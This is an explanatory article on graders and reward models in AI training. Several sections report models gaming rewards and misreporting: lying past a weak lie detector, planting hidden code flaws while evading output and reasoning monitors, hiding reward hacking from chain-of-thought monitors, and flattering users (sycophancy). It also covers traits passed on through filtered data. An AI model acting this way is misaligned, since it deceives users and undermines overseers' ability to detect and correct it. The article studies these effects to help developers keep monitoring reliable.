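The study also compared update schedules. Retraining the grader and the model from scratch after every 25,600 labels worked better than a single round of training, and updating both after every 64 labels worked better still. Earlier methods with continuous updates tended to collapse after a while. Adding a small positive amount to every training signal prevented this. Simulated people supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, so the tenfold saving may not carry over fully to real users.

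Comparing grader variants won't reveal an error they all make, so a developer should split the labelling budget among three groups: outputs on which the graders disagree, suspected exploits, and a random sample that includes outputs the grader scored highly.

The form of the label matters too. Meta's annotators compare pairs of answers and also record specific faults, such as needless refusals and repeated stock phrases. The team filters out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the grader is less likely to learn those features as shortcuts.

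#### Choosing who supplies the labels

The labels need to come from a source that doesn't share the old grader's errors, such as experts or thorough software tests. The same kinds of source suit an independent audit.

User behaviour is plentiful but noisy. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators and used predictions of user behaviour as a supplement. Of the signals they tried, they used only two to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs up.

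#### Keeping old labels and restarting the model

The developer should normally train the new grader on old and new labels together, because the old labels help it keep recognizing earlier exploits and judging ordinary outputs correctly. The developer should correct or remove any old labels based on rules that have since changed. Using both sets makes each update take more compute, so a team with a large archive may have to train on a sample of it that includes every confirmed exploit.

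If an independent measure has fallen or the model's outputs have lost variety, the developer should restart training from a version that predates the damage. Wolf and colleagues' results support going back to the base model, and Meta's training process likewise starts from the original Llama 3.1 model. Cursor instead keeps updating its current model, which is much faster and makes sense while independent measures are still improving. In either case, the developer should save earlier versions, since training with a better grader may not repair an overoptimised model.

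#### Testing the new grader

Before deploying the new grader, the developer should score the same stored outputs with both the old and new graders, and raise the acceptance threshold if the new one is more generous. The developer should then measure β and the false-reject rate on fresh outputs from the current model, and check that the new grader rejects every known exploit.

Tests comparing the old and new graders need labels that neither has learned from. If a team spends its whole labelling budget on retraining, it will have no independent way to tell whether the new grader is better. Setting aside a random fifth of each new batch for testing would avoid this. Once those labels enter a later training set, the team needs new ones for the next test.

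## Deciding whether one grader should both gate traffic and train the model

A developer with one good grader can use it to gate traffic, to produce training targets, or both. Using it for both teaches the model the standard the gate applies, removes known faults that the gate would otherwise block repeatedly, and leaves the developer with one grader to maintain instead of two. The objection is that a signal becomes a worse measure of a model once the model trains on it, so the gate weakens where the model has adapted.

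Both effects appear in the 1,000-output example, where one round of imitating accepted outputs cuts the model's error rate from 30 to 16 per cent but raises β from 0.40 to 0.85. The gate then triggers 108 replacements per thousand requests instead of 250, which lowers running costs, but it lets 136 wrong answers through to users, up from 120.

The errors users see depend on the model's error rate multiplied by β. Using one grader for both gating and training is worthwhile when training cuts the error rate by a larger factor than it raises β.

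### The case for training on the grader

AI safety researchers debated this choice on their forums in 2025 and 2026. They mostly discussed graders that look for misbehaviour, which they call monitors, detectors or proxies. These graders often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The researchers asked whether training on such a grader makes a model aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, or only better at passing the grader's checks.

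Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that all training pushes a model to score well on an imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals, and calls for experiments to find out what goes wrong. He also argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so a grader doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as fooling it is harder than learning to behave well.

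*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that training on imperfect measures has worked so far. Standard methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI already train on human or AI judgments of whether an output looks good. According to the post, the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest, despite faults such as overselling incomplete work.

It also collects experiments on when such training teaches evasion. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, the research group FAR used a lie detector to help label training data. Under reinforcement learning, models lied more than 85 per cent of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. They lied less than 25 per cent of the time if it caught more than about 80 per cent, if a strong penalty kept them close to an honest original, or if they were trained on preference pairs instead of by reinforcement learning. In an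 Anthropic experiment, a model rewarded for planting hidden flaws in code learned to evade a monitor of its outputs and, separately, a monitor of its reasoning. When it was trained against both together, reasoning no longer helped it plant flaws undetected.

These results support training on graders that are accurate and varied. The grader in the 1,000-output example catches only 60 per cent of errors, which in FAR's experiment would have put it in the range where models learned to lie. That range comes from one set-up, though, and may differ for other tasks.

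### The case for holding it back

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, takes the opposing view that developers should train on a model's final output but never on the technique used to work out how the model produced it. Training on that technique teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer see misbehaviour where they most need to. Read strictly, this rule allows training on an output grader, but the same reasoning applies if that grader is also the developer's only means of finding bad outputs. The alignment researcher John Wentworth extends the argument to outputs, arguing that rewarding outputs that look good already makes the remaining problems harder to find.

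MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical example. Suppose only one training method in ten produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. A developer tries methods at random and discards every model that fails. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains against the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, nearly every model passes and the chance that a model is aligned probably stays at about 10 per cent.

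He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a phrase, anyone who can do it probably speaks French, but if you advertise the phrase around the corner first, you will find someone who has just looked it up.

A gate that never trains the model works like the surprise question, because the model hasn't adapted to it. In the 1,000-output example, this gate lets through 120 wrong answers per thousand outputs for as long as the model and its traffic stay the same.

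#### The replies

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* answers MacDermott with Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test may bring the ratio in brackets down to 1, so that passing is no evidence of alignment. But it may also improve the odds before the test. Even with a useless test, the developer would do better than MacDermott's 50 per cent if training raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, but holding the test back would be better if the share rose only to 30 per cent. The post suggests that training on a test may help most early on, before the model is capable enough to fake its answers.

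Another objection is cost. In MacDermott's example only 18 per cent of models pass, so a developer would train between five and six for each one kept, and one commenter imagined runs costing $10 billion each. Cost matters less for a gate, which discards single answers rather than whole models. Another commenter pointed out that training methods tend to succeed or fail together, so discarding models would gain little. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some methods work and others don't.

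In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen argued that it is essential to have some detector that is never used in training. He expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which he considers the wrong burden of proof. Nanda answered that detectors vary widely, so one kind may still work after training has broken another.

The same dispute arose in the comments on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. One commenter argued that a developer can tell only from a held-out measure whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The author replied that thinking through a set-up also provides some evidence, and that parents seldom avoid teaching their children something just so they can use it as a test, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect.

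For a developer running a gate, the commenter has the better argument. Reasoning about the set-up can suggest whether β will rise but not by how much, and the size of the rise determines whether sharing the grader helps or harms users. The post itself recommends keeping some detectors out of training, so the two sides mainly disagree over how many.

### Google's evidence from Gemini 4 Argon

Experiments on written reasoning show how a model can adapt to a grader. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as making software tests pass without writing a working program. Adding a reasoning monitor to the reward improved both ability and behaviour under light optimisation. With more optimisation, the model kept hacking but stopped making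 it obvious in its reasoning. One critic, Josh Levy, noted that the monitor had access to the reasoning but not the code edits, so hiding the intention may have been the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds evidence from a company's own training. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

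| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who relied on the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks, so reading it could still catch many individual cases, but it had become a misleading measure of whether hacking was rising or falling.

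In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning reduced this wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, since hacking can also increase during reinforcement learning when nothing penalises the reasoning.

The result is relevant to graders in general because a grader can penalize only the faults it detects. A model can avoid the penalty by no longer committing the fault or by committing it in a form the grader misses, and the reward is the same either way. A customer-support model might learn to stop inventing refund rules, or to phrase invented rules so they look like quotations from company policy.

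Outputs are probably harder to disguise than reasoning, because a model can leave an admission out of its reasoning without changing its work, while a wrong answer has to appear in the output. Google's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to an output gate. Even so, once a model has trained on a grader, fewer rejections from that grader are no longer good evidence that the model has improved.

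A steady overall score can mislead too. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, discusses an error at OpenAI that affected the grader used in 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. The review describes a hypothetical model that occasionally mentions misaligned goals and is penalised only when it does. The model could learn to omit only those mentions, and its overall monitorability score, which measures how much its reasoning reveals, would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely. Anyone running a gate should still measure β separately for the most serious faults, because an average could hide that the grader no longer catches one of them.

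### Which verdicts are safer to train on

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies had inconsistent results on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict?*, propose that the outcome depends on how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the final output. They predict that monitoring gets worse if the two rewards conflict, stays the same if they are unrelated and improves if they are aligned. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative and were difficult to optimise.

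The same test seems useful for output graders, although Kaufmann and colleagues did not study them. A formatting rule rarely conflicts with doing the task, so the easiest response is to follow it. But a penalty for falsely claiming that code works conflicts with a reward for appearing to finish the job, so the model gains from finding false claims that the grader accepts. A developer could train on the formatting verdicts and keep the false-claim detector out of training.

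The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers not train a model's written reasoning to "look nice", so that monitoring it remains useful.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Main cost | What it still measures | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader for both jobs | Little beyond running the grader | Failures of kinds the grader still detects | The grader is an exact or nearly exact check |
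| Separate graders | Building a second grader and keeping it out of training | Errors that the gate catches and the training grader misses | The two graders make different errors, and a missed error is serious |
| One grader with an independent audit | Regular expert review or full testing | The true error rate and β, after a delay | People can establish the truth for a sample, and an error can wait until the next audit |
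| Training only on confirmed cases | Human review of every training case | Errors the gate detects, with less adaptation to its mistakes | Faults are serious, rare or disputed, and a few examples are enough |

Using one grader for both jobs is reasonable when its check comes close to measuring actual correctness, as thorough software tests do. With a learned grader and no audit, the developer sees lower costs and fewer rejections whether the model is improving or just learning to satisfy the grader.

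**Separate graders** help only as far as their errors differ. In the 1,000-output example, 136 wrong answers get through after the first round, 133 with hidden errors and 3 with visible ones. A second grader that caught half of the hidden errors but was otherwise the same would let through about 70, while one that missed the same hidden errors would still let through 136. Training a small gate on the larger grader's verdicts, as LinkedIn did, saves money but does not make the two independent. With separate graders, the gate may also reject more of the model's correct answers, because the model learns a different standard from the one the gate applies.

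A grader held out of training can also degrade when a developer trains the model on a related grader. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on a grader of outputs can make a grader of reasoning less reliable. The developer therefore has to measure the gate's β after each training round, even though the model never trained on the gate's verdicts.

Keeping a grader out of training also takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. Even without such errors, engineers can weaken a held-out gate by adjusting the training method until the gate rejects less. MacDermott accepts that such repeated selection can make a test less useful, though he says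 it is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test directly.

Nanda suggests a less resource-intensive form of separation for probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A developer trains the model against a frozen probe, then builds a new probe to examine the finished model. He expects this would probably work, but worries that if the probe were retrained throughout the run, a later one would find nothing. This concern is specific to probes. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining output graders on fresh, reliable labels reduced overoptimisation.

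**One grader with an independent audit** keeps most of the savings from sharing and shows when sharing has stopped working. The audit doesn't strengthen the gate, so undetected errors keep reaching users until the developer acts on the results. It should report undetected errors per thousand requests as well as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the example, that share falls from 16 to 15 per cent after the first round, but the gate lets through more wrong answers because it accepts more outputs.

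**Training only on confirmed cases** keeps the grader's mistaken verdicts out of the training data. In the example, reviewing the rejected outputs would remove the 70 false rejects but find none of the hidden errors. The 750 accepted outputs contain 100 hidden errors, so reviewers would have to check about 1,500 accepted outputs to find 200.

People who confirm a fault can also choose a better response than a penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests repairing the task that made a shortcut possible, or describing the fault in general terms and training the model on a principle that rules it out. According to the post, these methods are likely to teach less evasion than penalising each detected case. Filtering out bad examples may not be enough, because in an experiment the post cites, a model trained on another model's filtered outputs still learned to hack.

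For most products, one grader with an independent audit is the best starting point, because a second grader would need an audit anyway to show that its errors are different from the first's. A separate gate is worth adding when an undetected error could do serious harm before the next audit. The developer can also divide the work by type of fault. A coding assistant's grader could both gate and train on formatting and tone, while a held-out detector looks for false claims about test results. Engineers would confirm each of the detector's findings before it enters the training data.

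## Finding and removing a habit the grader has passed on

A developer may discover a fault in a grader only after several models have learned from it. Correcting the grader prevents new damage, but the current model still has the habit, and the stored outputs that will train the next model still contain it. OpenAI faced both problems when its models began talking about goblins.

### The goblin case

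OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Both words were still too rare to seem alarming, and the team found the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

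This time the team looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added standing instructions (a system prompt) to their conversations. The "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

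The prompt explained part of the difference, but the rise from release to release suggested that training was amplifying the habit. With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared outputs generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others from the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs mentioning these creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

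OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if they tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 outputs with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to 3 without it.

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps, for which its evidence varies:

| Step | Evidence |
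|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | Known, because OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| Some rewarded outputs contain the tic | Measured in the comparison of matched outputs |
| The tic appears more often in new outputs | Measured during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Those outputs become examples for the model to imitate | Partly measured: a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, but OpenAI does not say which model wrote them |
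| The model produces the tic more readily | Inferred from the rise in GPT-5.5 |

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the loop, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the faulty reward was still acting on GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause. Separating the two would require training one version without the reward and another without the creature examples, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

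The 76.2 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without the number of datasets. If there were 21, the smallest number that gives this percentage, a reward with no preference would still favour the creature outputs in at least 16 of them by chance about one time in 75. The figure also doesn't measure the size of the preference.

#### Why the habit left the Nerdy personality

A later laboratory study suggests that reusing the outputs may have mattered. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight models on answers that mentioned goblins, always under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit remained mostly confined to that prompt, with a rate of goblin mentions 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

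The result changed when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a specific system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

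Training under a specific prompt barely spread the habit by itself, but after the earlier training it raised the rate outside that prompt from 46 to 68 per cent. If Nerdy outputs entered OpenAI's general fine-tuning data, they could have made later models susceptible in the same way, so that each further reward for the Nerdy style affected every personality. This mechanism is plausible but may not be what happened, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, while OpenAI's models learned it from a reward.

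### A procedure for tracing and repair

OpenAI's investigation can be turned into a procedure for other habits. Steps 4 and 8 go beyond what OpenAI describes.

1. Write a rule or train a classifier that detects the feature, and run it on stored outputs from earlier models to find when the rate began to rise.
2. Break the rate down by system prompt, product and model version. A concentration in one condition suggests examining the rewards used there.
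3. For each prompt, take the average score of outputs with the feature and subtract the average score of outputs without it. Do this separately for every reward.
4. Edit the feature out of some outputs, leave everything else alone, and score both versions.
5. Measure the feature's rate in saved versions of the model from throughout training, both in and out of the rewarded condition.
6. Search the training data for the feature and for others like it.
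7. Correct or remove the reward, then filter the data.
8. Test the next model on the same prompts as before, with any instruction that suppresses the habit switched off.

Step 4 is needed because matched outputs can differ in more than one way. An answer with a goblin in it may also be funnier or more vivid than the others, and a reward for playfulness would favour it even if the goblin itself added nothing to the score. Suppose the goblin answers to a prompt average 0.82 and the others 0.74. If replacing the goblins with plain comparisons lowers their average only to 0.81, most of the gap comes from something else, and filtering out goblins would leave that cause in place.

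Related features are easy to miss in step 6. OpenAI's search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that deleted every example mentioning an animal would have removed useful ones, so someone has to read a sample of the matches before deleting them.

The order in step 7 matters because a reward that still favours the habit will put it back into the data, and even a small scoring advantage grows over repeated rounds. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Retiring the personality reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking without retraining the model, because the prompt that elicited most of them was gone.

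For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it changes what users see without changing what the model has learned. If the next model is tested with the instruction still in place, a low rate of creature mentions won't show whether the repair worked. Developers should test without the instruction, using the command OpenAI published for starting Codex that way.

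The test also needs a large enough sample. If a word normally appears once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none even when the habit has made it five times as common. Counting words takes almost no compute once the model has written the answers. OpenAI's April account gives no rate for a model trained entirely after the repair, so it documents how the habit was found better than whether the repair worked.

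Some developers will want to keep the rewarded style but stop it from spreading. Zhao and colleagues tested a penalty that, during training under one system prompt, discourages changes to the answers the model gives with no system prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on goblin answers under a generic assistant prompt mentioned goblins in 50.5 per cent of answers under other prompts. The penalty cut this to 6.1 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt went from 60.1 to 64.0 per cent. The penalty therefore limits a habit's spread without removing the habit, and it needs a starting model that doesn't already have it.

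### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Nobody could have found this fault by searching for a word, and the update passed the main tests before launch.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including ones meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Another added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

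Adding a useful signal, such as user ratings, can make the combined reward favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but 0.5 lower on user ratings. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.14. If the primary reward's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. Neither reward has changed, so auditing each one separately would not reveal the shift. A developer should also run the matched comparison on the combined reward.

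Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in a trial that measures approval. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they didn't depend on user ratings.

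The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because the previous version was more balanced. The goblin habit had built up over several releases, so there was no equally recent version without it.

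OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler diagnosis. It attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help where users come to regret following bad advice, but people can also stay satisfied with advice that was wrong. In the later account, OpenAI also committed to more direct remedies. It would test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the metrics look good.

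To apply the tracing procedure to sycophancy, a developer first needs a way to measure how often it occurs. One option is to ask the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and record how often it changes a correct answer to agree with the user. Other forms of sycophancy, such as praising a poor plan, would need their own tests.

### When the data carries no visible sign

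Removing every example of the habit that a filter or reader can recognise may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

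Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and a language-model judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect varied by animal. It was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

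A self-training loop can create similar conditions, since its successive models often start from the same base. Restarting from the base model removes the habit from the weights, but training on the affected model's old outputs could bring some of it back, even if those outputs are filtered.

#### How far the effect extends

Later studies confirm the effect but disagree about how robust it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In one test, Qwen named Donald Trump as its preferred politician in 0.06 per cent of answers after training on a neutral teacher's numbers, and in 78 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour him. But when the teacher favoured certain animals, training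 made the model less likely to name them.

The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small addition to a model's weights. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained to continue number sequences from a teacher that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the prompt used in training, but only 13 per cent with an empty prompt.

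Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so full training isn't a reliable defence. They also tested whether the teacher and student must share a base. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent of students did, and their median increase was 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but the effect was usually slight.

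*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference. Telling a teacher to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters even the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. Another model represents owls differently, so imitating the numbers doesn't lead it to the same preference.

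These findings give a developer a reason to use a teacher from another model family when replacing suspect data. They don't show that every habit learned from a grader will pass through filtered data. Most of the experiments used a deliberately strong preference and trained the student on only one teacher's outputs, whereas a production dataset mixes many sources.

#### Looking for a trait nobody has named

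Testing the next model only for the original habit may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports transfer between different traits, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a search that doesn't require knowing the trait. The developer takes several datasets written by the same suspect model and trains a fresh copy of the base model on each. A trait of the writer should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task should change them by differing amounts. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

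S⁻¹Δ̄

The inverse of S reduces the influence of changes that vary widely. The developer then exaggerates the estimated direction in a model and reads that model's answers. In the experiments, the exaggerated models brought up the hidden favourite animal in unrelated conversations. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

The method produces a direction even when no trait exists, so a person has to judge what the direction represents. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. A habit such as padding could violate that assumption, because it may be stronger in essays than in code. The evidence so far comes from animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the method is promising for screening but not yet a standard way to remove a habit.

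### Records that make tracing possible

Inspecting the content of data can miss a trait, so Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where the data came from and testing the model that generated it. Egan and colleagues' method also depends on knowing which datasets share an author. Most of the records needed for this are short labels that a developer can attach to each example when the system creates it.

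| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| The model version that wrote the example, and its base model | Remove everything an affected version wrote, and identify students that share its base |
| The grader version, including its instructions and acceptance threshold | Find the verdicts that a faulty grader gave, and score those outputs again |
| The score from each reward, as well as the total | Find which reward favoured the habit, and whether the combination did |
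| The system prompt and product | Compare rates in and out of the rewarded condition |
| The example's origin: a person, a model's accepted output, or a teacher's replacement | Find out how the habit entered the data |
| The training runs that used the example | Identify every model that needs testing |

Records of where each training example came from allow a more thorough repair than a word filter. With them, a developer in OpenAI's position could remove every output written under the Nerdy reward, including those with its exaggerated style but no creatures. This would discard some good examples, so it makes most sense when the habit is harmful or hard to recognise.

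At least a sample of the rejected outputs is worth keeping too, because the matched comparison needs outputs that scored badly. If one model rewrites another's text, the record should name both models. In Gisler and colleagues' study, student models learned from one model's paraphrases of another model's sentences, and the preference they picked up came from the paraphraser.

Engineers need the list of training runs most urgently when a new model is in training. Once engineers confirm that a reward is faulty, they can use the list to find unfinished models that have learned from it and decide whether to stop, restart or repair each one before release.
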